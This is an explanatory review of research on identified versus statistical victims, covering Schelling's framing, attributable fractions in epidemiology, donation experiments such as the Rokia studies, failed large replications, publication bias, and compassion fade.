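# Identifiable victims and statistical harms: how people and governments respond to each

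## What identified and statistical victims are

Economists, psychologists and philosophers who write about danger and rescue often distinguish identified victims from statistical ones. The distinction goes back to *The life you save may be your own* (Schelling, 1968), an American economist's essay on how to value public programs that prevent deaths. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers send her so many coins that the post office can barely cope. He then imagined a report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise almost imperceptibly. He thought few people would cry over the report or send money.

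The girl is an identified victim, a particular person known to be suffering harm or at high risk of it. She would still be one even if nobody had published her name or picture. The hospital patients are statistical victims. Some of them can be expected to die who would otherwise have lived, but nobody can tell which ones. People reportedly tend to help an identified victim more than statistical victims with the same need, and researchers call this tendency the identifiable victim effect. Many writers on public policy believe it shapes government budgets as well as private giving.

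Schelling was mainly interested in the hospital patients. Banzhaf (2013) explains in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that Schelling wanted to leave the worth of any known person's life to moral argument and to ask what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. That question is the idea behind what economists now call the value of a statistical life. Schelling included the girl for contrast, but she differs from the patients in several ways. She is a child, readers know what she looks like, and she will certainly die soon without help. If people do favor her, nobody can tell from Schelling's two cases which of these differences is the reason.

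### Four differences that usually come together

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, were among the first to separate the ways identified victims differ from statistical ones. They noted that identified victims tend to be more vivid, that their deaths are usually certain if nobody acts, that they make up a large share of the people at risk, and that the decision about helping them comes after the accident or diagnosis rather than before. Later experimenters have drawn these distinctions somewhat differently. Four questions matter most for reading their results.

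One difference between identified and statistical victims is whether the victim has already been determined. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, varied this and almost nothing else. They gave people in Pittsburgh a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity that described four needy families. Some letters said the charity had already decided which family would get a house, and others said it would decide later. No donor learned which family it was, yet donors gave more when the charity had already chosen. This is about the weakest form of identification possible, since the donor knows only that a particular family has been chosen.

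In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) separates people whom a decision-maker can identify beforehand from people who can be identified only afterwards, such as the one worker in a crew who dies on a risky building project. Other victims are never identified. After a mass vaccination campaign, for example, nobody can say who would have died without it. There may be a true answer that no doctor could discover, or there may be no answer, because it would depend on chance infections that never took place. Żuradzki uses "statistical" only for people in this last position, which is narrower than both the usual sense and the one used here. The distinction matters in practice because people identified afterwards can complain, testify and receive compensation, which is impossible when there is no fact about who they are. Żuradzki knew of no experiment that had separated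 these levels of identifiability.

Giving personal details about a victim is different from determining who the victim is, although in ordinary life the two occur together. Schelling gave the girl an age and a hair color. Small and Loewenstein warned that when an experimenter does the same, donors may be responding to the kind of person described, and even a first name reveals something about the person. Details can also appear without a determined victim, as when a charity prints a portrait of an invented "typical" child.

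The number of victims is separate from whether they are identified. A passenger list identifies everyone on a plane, so a large group can consist entirely of identified victims. A single victim can also be unidentified. Żuradzki describes a case in which you can help either Alice or a group of four other women. Alice will die unless you help her, and exactly one of the four will die unless you help the group. One life is at stake on each side, but only Alice is identified. An experiment that compares one named child with a crowd of unnamed children changes both the number of victims and whether they are identified, so either could explain its result.

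Identified and statistical victims also differ in the share they make up of the people at risk. Jenni and Loewenstein wrote that if 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once a plane has crashed and killed everyone aboard, they are 120 out of 120. On this account, the difference is one of degree, ranging from a small risk spread across a whole population to certain death for everyone in a small group. If 25 people will die, each person's risk is 0.25 in a group of 100 and 0.0005 in a group of 50,000. This explanation did best of the four that Jenni and Loewenstein tested.

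This explanation also makes the preference harder to defend, because the size of the group depends partly on how it is described. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population can also be described as one that kills a tenth of the whole population. Jenni and Loewenstein saw little sense in treating the two differently, but they allowed that a person might, on reflection, find it worse for a disease to wipe out a family or people in one small area than to kill the same number of people scattered across a country.

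### Diffuse risks and diffuse losses

In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson imagines that a mine has collapsed on one miner, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would pay for safety work that lowers the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Either option would save about one life in expectation, but the difference is in how concentrated the risk is. The trapped miner bears all of it, whereas the other 100 each bear a small share.

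The hundred miners face a risk of serious harm that is spread among them. So do the residents in Banzhaf's example of a city of one million, where cleaner air would lower each person's risk of early death by one in 500,000. That change of 0.0002 percentage points is too small for any one resident to notice, but across the city it would be expected to prevent two early deaths.

Now suppose that a billing error takes one dollar from each of the same million residents. This loss is certain, and it is the same for everyone. Both cases count as diffuse harm, because each person either bears a small risk or loses a little, and people who write about "harms spread over millions" often treat them as the same. But the outcomes differ. The billing error leaves every resident a dollar poorer, while if the air gets dirtier by the amount in Banzhaf's example, on average two residents die and the other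 999,998 lose nothing. In a given year, the number of deaths might be none or five.

Anonymity is therefore the obstacle to sympathy only in the case of dirty air. Those deaths are as grave as any others, and if somebody could identify the people who died, their families would have stories as moving as the girl's. The victims of the billing error are easy to find because the company has their names on file, but none of them has a serious complaint. The moral questions also differ. Comparing the dirty air with a trapped miner means weighing many deaths against one, while comparing the billing error with him means deciding whether a large total loss of money can ever be as bad as a death.

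Real harms are often severe for some people and minor for others. Polluted air, for example, may kill a few people and give many others a cough. Small losses can also add up if they keep falling on the same people. Someone who loses a dollar every day for thirty years loses about $11,000.

### Counting deaths without finding the dead

Researchers usually show that statistical victims exist by comparing groups, since nobody can identify the individual victims. Suppose that 100,000 people are exposed to a pollutant and 300 of them die of some disease over ten years, when 200 would have died of it in that time without the pollutant. The other 100 are excess deaths. Medical records don't show which deaths these are, so a death picked at random from the 300 has a one in three chance of being an excess death.

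Epidemiologists call this one-third the attributable fraction, the share of cases in an exposed group that would not have occurred without the exposure. They usually work it out from the relative risk, written RR, which is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Here the risks are 300 and 200 in 100,000, so RR is 1.5. The excess risk as a share of the whole risk is then

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3.

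The fraction rises with the relative risk and is one-half when an exposure doubles the risk. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, cites the 1950s finding that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. For a relative risk of ten, the fraction is nine-tenths. Being a statistical victim is in this sense a matter of degree. Two-thirds of the deaths among people exposed to the pollutant would have happened within the ten years anyway, while only about a tenth of the smokers' lung cancer deaths would have happened without the cigarettes.

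The fraction can be read as the chance that the exposure caused a given person's death only under several assumptions. The figure of 200 has to be right, which requires a comparison group like the exposed group in everything relevant except the exposure. The person also has to be, as far as anyone knows, a random draw from the exposed people who died, a condition that Höfler (2005) sets out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Someone with an unusually heavy dose or another strong risk factor is not a random draw.

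People most often forget the assumption about timing. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that an exposure can hasten a death that would have occurred within the study period anyway. Such a death is not an excess death, because the person would have died by the end of the ten years without the exposure, but the exposure still helped to cause it. Each row below fits the 300 deaths in the example equally well.

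| Deaths the exposure did not affect | Deaths it brought forward within the ten years | Excess deaths | Share of deaths it helped to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100 | one-third |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | two-thirds |
| 0 | 200 | 100 | all |

The formula gives the chance of causation only in the top row, where the exposure either kills a person who would otherwise have escaped the disease for the whole ten years or does not change the date of death. The formula also requires that the exposure prevent no deaths. If the exposure hastened other deaths as well, the chance of causation is at least one-third and could be as high as 100%.

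Counting cases cannot show which row is correct, because that depends on how the exposure works in the body. Greenland and Robins imagined 24 leukemia cases among veterans of a nuclear test, six more than expected. The radiation was a cause of six cases if it caused mutations in six people and did not affect the rest, but it was a cause of all 24 if it made every case occur five years early. They also showed that the formula can mislead when researchers apply it to death rates. In one of their examples, an exposure halves every lifespan. The death rate doubles, so the formula gives one-half, even though the exposure hastened every death.

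Courts still have to decide about individuals. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that expert witnesses equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation so often that the mistake has entered precedents and legislation. Green and colleagues say plainly that deciding what caused one plaintiff's illness from studies of groups is beyond the limits of epidemiology, though judges have built up a body of law for doing it. In the example, a court that uses the formula to decide whether the pollutant more likely than not caused a death will turn away all 300 families, including the 100 who lost someone to an excess death.

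### What each kind of evidence can show

Experimenters can change one of the four differences and hold the others constant, so experiments are the best way to find out what people are responding to. However, the choices are usually small, often involving a few dollars from a student or a passer-by. Spending records cover real budgets and real deaths, but two programs that differ in who benefits generally differ in many other ways, and a budget line is a poor guide to anyone's motives. Case histories show the order of events, for instance whether a law changed before or after one person's story became known. But nobody can rerun the case without the story, and the cases that people remember are mostly those in which a story seemed to work. Surveys record what people think, or think they would do, which may differ from what they do when they have to give something up.

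Deciding whether people *ought* to favor identified victims takes moral argument, which can draw on these facts. Jenni and Loewenstein noted that if the preference comes from vividness, media coverage would determine who gets help from a government that followed it, which is hard to defend. A preference based on concern about how risks are shared would be easier to defend. Stefánsson defends giving priority to the trapped miner but accepts that many people who share that judgment may have reached it through faulty statistical reasoning.

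## Experiments on helping an identified person

In most experiments on identified victims, researchers tell some people about a particular person in need, tell others about a similar need without identifying anyone, and compare how much the two groups give. In the founding studies, published between 1997 and 2006, identified people usually received more. Later tests with far more participants have mostly found no difference.

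### The founding experiments

Jenni and Loewenstein asked participants for ratings instead of donations. Participants read short descriptions of accidents and risks and rated the importance of each from one to five, compared with other risks that the government handles. The descriptions differed in the features behind the researchers' four explanations, and the share of the people in danger whom a rescue could save affected the ratings most.

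Small and Loewenstein doubted that this was the full explanation, so they kept the size of the group the same in both experiments. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and some then lost them by drawing a bad card. Students who kept their tokens could share them with a student who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. Those who drew that number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterward gave $2.12. In the Habitat for Humanity experiment, the researchers paid 234 people $5 for an unrelated survey and then handed them the charity's letter. People gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not.

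The Habitat gap is at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). If the wording had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in twenty. The laboratory gap has a lower p-value (p = 0.02), but the researchers assigned students to conditions in whole groups of ten, so the 76 students provide fewer than 76 independent observations.

In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), the psychologists Kogut and Ritov varied both whether victims were identified and how many there were. Just over a hundred undergraduates at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a very expensive treatment. Some students also saw names, ages and pictures. Neither identification nor the number of children made an overall difference to how much students said they would contribute. But the two interacted, and students offered more for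 the single identified child than for the single unidentified child or either version of the group. These contributions were hypothetical, but Kogut and Ritov found a similar pattern in another experiment with real money.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) reported four experiments built around Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version had a picture of Rokia and said she was desperately poor and might starve. The other gave figures on hunger in Africa, including more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately. In the first experiment, with 121 participants, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures.

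Half of the participants in that experiment first read a short lesson saying that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. These participants gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical appeal. The lesson made giving more consistent, but only by reducing donations to Rokia. Small and colleagues worried that readers had taken it as a hint to give her less, so they ran another experiment with 99 people. Some lessons said that people react more to individuals, and others said that people react less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference.

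In an experiment with another 159 people, one letter combined Rokia's story with the figures on hunger. People gave an average of $2.38 when the letter described only the girl, $1.14 when it contained only the figures, and $1.43 when it contained both. Adding information about millions of other hungry people therefore reduced what they gave to her.

These letters differ in more than identification. Rokia is one child, while the figures cover millions of people in four other countries. Her letter also includes a picture and a promise that a gift will improve her life. Small and colleagues recognized that readers of the figures might have thought a few dollars would make little difference, and they designed their last experiment partly to address this. They had 165 people either do sums or answer questions about their feelings before reading a letter. People who had answered the questions about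 feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and those who had done sums gave her significantly less. The exercise did not significantly change donations for statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives gifts to identified victims and that deliberate thinking weakens it.

### A meta-analysis and its reanalysis

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found that people helped identified victims more, but the correlation was only r = 0.05. Donations in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a gap of about twenty cents, whereas people in that experiment who read about Rokia gave $1.66 more than those who read statistics. Lee and Feeley thought the effect was reliable mainly in certain circumstances, such as when an appeal for money showed a photograph of a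 single poor child who bore little responsibility for the need.

Even twenty cents may be an overestimate, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find a difference, which tends to inflate the average of published results. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with methods that correct for this. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and estimated the average effect at r = 0.002, which would be less than one cent in the example above. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Even before any correction, the largest studies in the collection suggested little or no effect; one with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004.

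Even if the average effect is near zero, there could still be a real effect in particular circumstances, such as when the victim is a photographed child, as Lee and Feeley reported. But researchers identified those circumstances by sorting through the same published studies, and publication bias can distort these results as easily as it distorts the average.

### The large replications

Maier and colleagues also ran a far replication of the Rokia experiments, testing the same idea with a substantially different procedure. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public register of replication attempts, gives their estimate as 0.000 in its entry for *Sympathy and callousness*. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, identification would explain 0.3% of the variation in donations. Because the procedure changed, this is stronger evidence against a general identifiable victim effect than against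 the particular result Small and colleagues obtained on one campus.

Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, stayed closer to the study they were replicating, Kogut and Ritov's Israeli experiment with one or eight sick children. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 1,835. Participants read that a new drug could save the child or children if donors raised $500,000, and then said how much of an imaginary $5 payment they would give. The researchers used the original pictures, slightly distorted, and replaced the Israeli names with American ones.

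The replication found no effect of identification, no effect of the number of children and no interaction between the two. After allowing for the other factors, the interaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in contributions in the original experiment and 0.1% in the replication. Identified children also caused no more distress or sympathy than unidentified ones.

Majumder and colleagues had added groups in which the children had Russian names and were described as Russian. Participants offered these children about a quarter of a standard deviation less than they offered children described as American. They also offered them less than they offered children about whom they had no personal details. The experiment could therefore detect a modest difference. It also shows that identifying a victim can reduce help if it reveals that the victim belongs to a less favored group.

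*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) reports a third large test, which used real money. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected the data. The researchers recruited 3,671 participants for two experiments through the online platform Prolific. Each participant could take 60 pence and leave 10 pence for a poor child, or take 50 pence and give the child 50 pence. One experiment varied only whether the researchers had already drawn the child from a group or would do so later. When participants knew what each option paid, 93% made the generous choice for a child already drawn and 92% for a child still to be drawn. In the other experiment, the researchers had selected the child in advance for everyone, but only some participants saw a photograph and learned the child's name, age, gender and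 nationality. Of these participants, 91% chose generously, compared with 93% of the others.

Vu and colleagues think that these results reflect a ceiling, because more than nine people in ten already helped an unidentified child at a cost of 10 pence and identification could hardly raise that number. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the rest of their data very well. Other participants saw only their own payments and had to click a button to learn what the child would get. When their interests conflicted with the child's, only about 60% of these participants made the generous choice. That share had plenty of room to rise, yet identification again made no significant difference. Vu and colleagues reply that the uncertainty itself might have suppressed an effect, which their experiments cannot rule out.

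The Replication Atlas lists only these two attempts, both from 2024, to replicate the Rokia experiments or Kogut and Ritov's study, and both failed. It lists no attempt to replicate the work of Maier and colleagues. There may be other attempts that nobody has entered in the register. Even so, a large, close replication of the Rokia experiments, with real money handed over in person, would be the most useful missing test.

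### Evidence that favors identified victims

In *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies. They concluded that emphasizing individual beneficiaries was one of the most robust ways for a charity to raise more money. They last searched for studies in March 2021, before any of the three large replications appeared.

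The advice is also less relevant to identification than to the number of victims. It rests on a single meta-analysis, in which Butts and colleagues compared appeals for one victim with appeals for more and found an effect of r = 0.13. This comparison measures compassion fade, the fall in sympathy or help as the number of victims rises, and a charity could present a single beneficiary without identifying anyone. Saeri and colleagues rated their certainty about every effect in the review as low. Many of the reviews they relied on had neglected publication bias, and many of the underlying experiments involved less than $10.

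*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) provides better support. It reports ten experiments with 9,187 participants. Two of the experiments dealt with identified victims, one using children with cancer and the other adults with COVID-19. Some participants judged a single medical project (separate evaluation). Others saw two projects side by side (joint evaluation) or had to choose one of the two. They rated how attractive a project was and decided how much of a hypothetical budget it should receive.

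The table shows some of Erlandsson's results. The ratings and budget shares come from people who saw only one project, and the last column comes from people who had to choose between projects. In the bottom two rows, the projects differ in how many of the patients in need they can treat, and none of the patients is identified.

| Project A and project B | Rating out of 100 (A, B) | Share of budget (A, B) | Chose A over B |
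|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identified children, 3 unidentified children | 87, 80 | 59%, 55% | 73% |
| 3 identified adults, 3 unidentified adults | 70, 60 | 33%, 33% | 65% |
| 1 identified child, 3 unidentified children | 80, 80 | 57%, 55% | 13% |
| 1 identified adult, 3 unidentified adults | 56, 60 | 28%, 33% | 13% |
| 6 of 6 patients, 6 of 100 patients | 79, 44 | 51%, 28% | 84% |
| 4 of 4 patients, 6 of 100 patients | 73, 44 | 44%, 28% | 46% |

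When both projects would help the same number of patients, people rated the one for identified patients seven to ten points higher than the one for unidentified patients. They did not give it significantly more of the budget when they saw it alone, but they did when they saw both projects together, and most chose it when they had to pick one. This is evidence that people can prefer identified victims when the options are otherwise equal. The preference was weak, though, as only 13% would save one identified patient instead of three unidentified ones.

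When people evaluated the projects separately, the single identified patient did as well as three unidentified children. People more likely had trouble judging whether three patients is a large or small number without a comparison than favored the identified child. When Erlandsson presented the projects side by side, the project that saved three people received about 70% of the budget in both experiments.

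### Why the results conflict

Whether the money was real or hypothetical does not explain why some experiments found an effect and others did not. Small and Loewenstein raised the possibility that people might react less to imaginary decisions than to real ones, after a follow-up survey with no money at stake failed to show why people had favored the family already chosen. But Kogut and Ritov found their interaction with hypothetical contributions, and Majumder and colleagues, who also used hypothetical contributions, did not. Vu and colleagues used real money and found no effect, although the amounts were too small for their experiments to settle the question.

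The use of online participants matches the pattern better. The founding experiments on donations used students or people approached in public, while Majumder's and Vu's teams recruited online. Perhaps a letter and an envelope hold people's attention better than a web page does. But online participants also responded to victims. More than 90% of Vu's participants gave up money for a child when they knew the consequences, and Erlandsson's online participants rated identified patients more highly. The online studies were also much larger than the early ones, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the setting or the number of participants accounts for the different results.

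People may also have seen so many charity appeals with a child's face that they no longer respond to them. None of these experiments measured how familiar people were with such appeals. Majumder and colleagues collected their data in 2019, at least 14 years after the original, but they doubted that the gap mattered because other replications had reproduced psychological findings from 1985 and 1997. Those replications are weak evidence here, because the findings concerned how people rate themselves and how they think about money, and charity advertising has no obvious bearing on either. A better reason to doubt this explanation is that such appeals were already common when the effect seemed strong. In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein used the "poster child" of medical fundraising as a familiar example.

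The upper limit on donations could also have hidden a difference. Average contributions in Majumder's replication were about $3 out of a possible $5, and roughly 36% of those who read about an identified American child or children offered the full amount. Kogut and Ritov had set no limit. But a difference did appear in Small and Loewenstein's Habitat experiment, which had the same $5 limit, even though 49% of the people who read about a family that had already been chosen gave the full amount.

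Publication bias explains more of the drop in effect size than any other factor. The first Rokia experiment had about 30 people in each of its four groups. Donations varied so much that a difference between two groups of that size had to reach about a dollar to be statistically significant. If the true difference is twenty cents, most experiments of that size will find nothing, and those that do reach significance will exaggerate it at least fivefold. When journals favor significant results, the published effects will be large at first and shrink once somebody runs a large study, which is what happened. This doesn't require misconduct by the original researchers or prove that their results were accidents, but it does mean that the early averages are poor estimates of how much a name or a face increases donations.

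### What could make identification matter

The usual explanation is that a specific person arouses sympathy or distress and a number does not. Kogut and Ritov found that distress partly accounted for the differences in what their students would contribute. In the first experiment by Small and colleagues, however, readers of Rokia's story and readers of the figures did not differ significantly in how upset, sympathetic and touched they said they felt. The researchers pointed out that feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). With about 30 people per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

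If sympathy works by intuition and deliberation weakens it, encouraging people to trust their intuition should increase giving. A meta-analysis of 60 studies, included in the review by Saeri and colleagues, found that this encouragement had no effect on donations. The studies covered giving in general, so they do not directly contradict the experiment with the sums, but they make its explanation less plausible.

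The evidence on perceived responsibility is similar. In Small and Loewenstein's follow-up survey, 42 students read one of the two versions of the Habitat letter. They felt about equally responsible for the family, and about equally sympathetic, whether or not the charity had already chosen it. Majumder and colleagues found that participants who felt more responsible also offered more money, but participants did not feel more responsible for a single identified victim. They also felt less responsible for the Russian children.

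Vu and colleagues focused on guilt, distinguishing people who give because they care about the child from people who "give in" because they would feel bad about refusing. People who give in should welcome an excuse not to know the consequences, and more than half of the participants did not click the button to learn them. But participants did not avoid the information more often when the child was identified, as they should have if identification made refusal more uncomfortable. In the experiment with the photograph, 52% avoided it for the identified child and 57% for the unidentified child, a difference well within chance. People who scored higher on empathy, felt more responsible or were more prone to guilt made the generous choice more often, whether or not the child was identified.

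Emotion, responsibility and guilt all help to predict who gives, but there is little sign that identifying the victim changes any of them. If identification does not change donations, there is also no effect on giving for them to explain.

There is much stronger evidence that people respond to the share of a group that help can reach. In Erlandsson's experiments, people rated a project that could treat all six patients in need about 30 points higher than one that could treat six out of a hundred. When each person saw only one project, even one that could treat four out of four patients scored far above one that could treat six out of a hundred. Erlandsson suggests that a low proportion makes help seem like a drop in the bucket. Butts and colleagues' meta-analysis fits this idea, since the sense that a donation would make a difference explained more of the preference for smaller numbers of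 victims than empathy did.

This could account for much of the original gap between Rokia and the figures. A donor who helps Rokia solves the whole problem in the letter, since she is one child out of one, while a dollar toward hunger among 11 million people barely reduces it. But if this is the reason, the charity could get the same result with an unidentified child, or with a village small enough to feed completely. This explanation also doesn't account for the Habitat experiment, because the charity would help one family out of four in both versions of that letter. The preference for high proportions also weakened considerably when people had to choose. In Erlandsson's two experiments on proportions, only 46% and 38% chose to treat four patients who made up all or most of those in need rather than six out of a hundred.

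### From small donations to politics

These experiments provide good evidence on a narrow question. When a charity has somebody's attention and asks for a few dollars, identifying the beneficiary will probably not raise the average gift by much, and may not raise it at all. Identified victims might still influence governments in several ways that the experiments did not test.

Most importantly, these experiments leave out how victims come to people's attention. Small and colleagues told participants to read the letter, and Vu and Erlandsson excluded people who failed attention checks. This makes sense for studying how people react to information, but it gives statistical victims attention they might never get outside an experiment. When 18-month-old Jessica McClure was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987, television covered the rescue live and her family received more than $700,000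 in donations. An experiment with a prepared letter cannot show how many of those donors would have heard of her, or of anyone else in danger, without the television coverage.

Donating in an experiment also differs from supporting a policy. A participant who gives a dollar to Rokia has one dollar less, while a voter who supports a rescue or a new safety law personally pays almost none of the cost. Legislators also respond to organized groups, which identified victims or their families can form. The size of the effect on individual donations therefore does not establish the size of any effect on laws.

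Jenni and Loewenstein asked participants to rate what the government ought to attend to, and Erlandsson made participants choose between two competing projects. Both tasks are closer to political judgments, and the results suggest that people care more about the proportion or number of people saved than about whether those people can be identified. But the participants were answering questionnaires and did not have to explain their decisions to the relatives of the person they had decided against.

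## Experiments on how concern changes with the number of victims

An appeal for Rokia differs from an appeal for millions of hungry people in the number of victims as well as in whether they are identified, and psychologists have studied the effect of number separately. Many of their experiments test a 2007 argument by Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the Rokia experiments, that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of lives at stake.

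### Three curves

If every life counts equally, concern should be proportional to the number of victims. Slovic also saw a case for concern growing faster than the number, because very large losses can destroy a community. But he argued that people's actual concern either rises by less with each additional victim, or is greatest for a single victim, starts to fall at two and eventually collapses.

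The flattening curve comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. A light four times as intense as another may look only twice as bright. Researchers describe such cases with a power function: sensation is proportional to N^β, where N is the size of the stimulus and β is less than one. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) cites an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars and β was 0.32. At that value, a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as bad. When people saw the same tolls as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, so their judgments were almost proportional to the number of deaths.

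The table shows what each curve predicts when one more person is in danger. Concern for a single victim is set to 1, and the flattening curve uses the exponent of 0.32.

| Curve | From 1 to 2 victims | From 10,000 to 10,001 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Rises by 1 | Rises by 1 |
| Flattening | Rises by 0.25 | Rises by 0.0006 |
| Collapsing | Falls | Hardly changes, because little concern is left |

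The flattening and collapsing curves both describe psychic numbing, a weakening emotional response to loss of life as its scale grows, but only the collapsing curve predicts compassion fade. Cameron and Payne (2011) point out in *Escaping Affect* that psychologists have used "collapse of compassion" to mean both a decrease in feeling and the lack of an increase.

### The same rescue in a larger crisis

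If concern flattens as the number of victims grows, saving a fixed number of people should seem less valuable when more people are in danger. With an exponent of 0.32, saving 4,500 people in a refugee camp where all 11,000 are at risk should seem about ten times as valuable as saving 4,500 in a camp where all 250,000 are. This would be a case of the proportion effect. *Compassion Fade and the Challenge of Environmental Conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes that effect from a preference for single victims.

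Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 undergraduates to imagine being an official in a small developing country with several programs to consider. Two of the programs would give clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a small camp and one in a large camp, and each would save 4,500 lives. The students first compared each water program with a program for better roads and a program for more jobs, on a scale from −6 to 6 where positive numbers favored the refugees. The program in the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the one in the large camp scored −0.20. When the researchers then asked the students to compare the camps directly, 44% said it was better to help the smaller one, 14% chose the larger one, and the rest had no preference.

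In their next experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from zero to eight, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. The students would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59%. These figures exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. Riots or new infections might make aid less effective in a large camp, but few students in the first experiment had mentioned this. The gap between small and large camps in the plane experiment was also no wider when clean water was scarcest.

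In a third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students ranked three treatments together, knowing how many people each would save, the most common order was by number saved.

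*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 online participants in Britain and the United States. In all three replications of the experiment with roads and jobs, participants favored saving 4,500 people in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. In one of them, this preference was stronger than the opposite preference had been in the original experiment. Both replications of the experiment with planes reproduced the original result. After allowing for other factors, camp size accounted for 55% of the variation in the original ratings and for 62% and 24% in the replications.

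The wording of the two experiments may explain much of this difference. In the experiment with planes, students read that the plane would raise the supply of clean water from 5% to 50% of what a small camp needed, or from 5% to 7% in a large one. The figure of 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction. Anyone who judged by the percentages would see a much bigger benefit in the small camp. In the other experiment, participants weighed refugees against roads or jobs at home, and they may have taken a camp of 250,000 as a sign of a worse emergency. Ziano and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for the conflicting results: the method of comparison and the priority people give their own country.

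People therefore respond to proportions when a description draws attention to them. In another experiment by Slovic and colleagues, students supported an airport safety measure more when it was described as saving 98% of 150 lives than a separate group did when it was described as saving 150 lives. Support was higher even when the figure was 85%. But the three failures suggest that a larger crisis does not by itself make the same rescue seem less worthwhile.

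### One child, two children and eight

The proportion effect depends on people whom the help will not reach. To test for compassion fade, researchers have to vary the number of people an appeal is meant to help. Kogut and Ritov did this by comparing appeals for one sick child with appeals for eight. The singularity effect is the tendency to help one victim more than a group with the same need.

Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic tested the smallest possible increase, from one victim to two. They let Swedish students donate their earnings from another experiment to Rokia, to a boy from Mali called Moussa, or to both children. Students gave less to the pair than to either child alone, and felt less positive about giving to the pair. The correlation between feelings and donations was 0.52 for each child alone but 0.19 for the pair. Based on this experiment, Slovic suggested that concern might start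 to fall as early as the second victim. Västfjäll and colleagues also reported in 2014 that people felt more empathy and distress for one child than for several.

The largest collection of such results is in *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 participants. It found that people helped larger groups less. The review by Saeri and colleagues, which relies on this meta-analysis, gives the average correlation as 0.13. If donations varied as much as they did in the first Rokia experiment, a correlation of that size would mean a gap of about fifty cents. Participants expected that helping a larger group would have less impact and feel less good, and both expectations helped to explain why they helped less. Empathetic concern for the victims did not differ significantly with the size of the group, so on this evidence "compassion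 fade" is a misleading name for the effect.

The samples in the meta-analysis averaged about 140 people, and a study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.13 only about a third of the time. Publication bias could therefore have inflated the average effect, as Maier and colleagues concluded for the identifiable victim effect, although the estimate they started from was smaller. Individual results also conflict. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) lists published experiments that found no difference between one victim and many, and one in which people gave slightly more to the larger group. The large replication by Majumder and colleagues also found no effect of the number of victims.

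Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) found the singularity effect in both studies reported in *Thinking, good and bad?* They told students in Israel and Sweden about either one child with cancer or eight, giving names and photographs, and asked whether they would donate part of a raffle prize if they won. Among the Israelis given no further instructions, 93% were willing to donate to the single child and 73% to the group. In Sweden the figures were 78% and 65%. The Israelis also offered more money to the single child, an average of 65 shekels out of 100 compared with 39, but the amounts in Sweden did not differ significantly.

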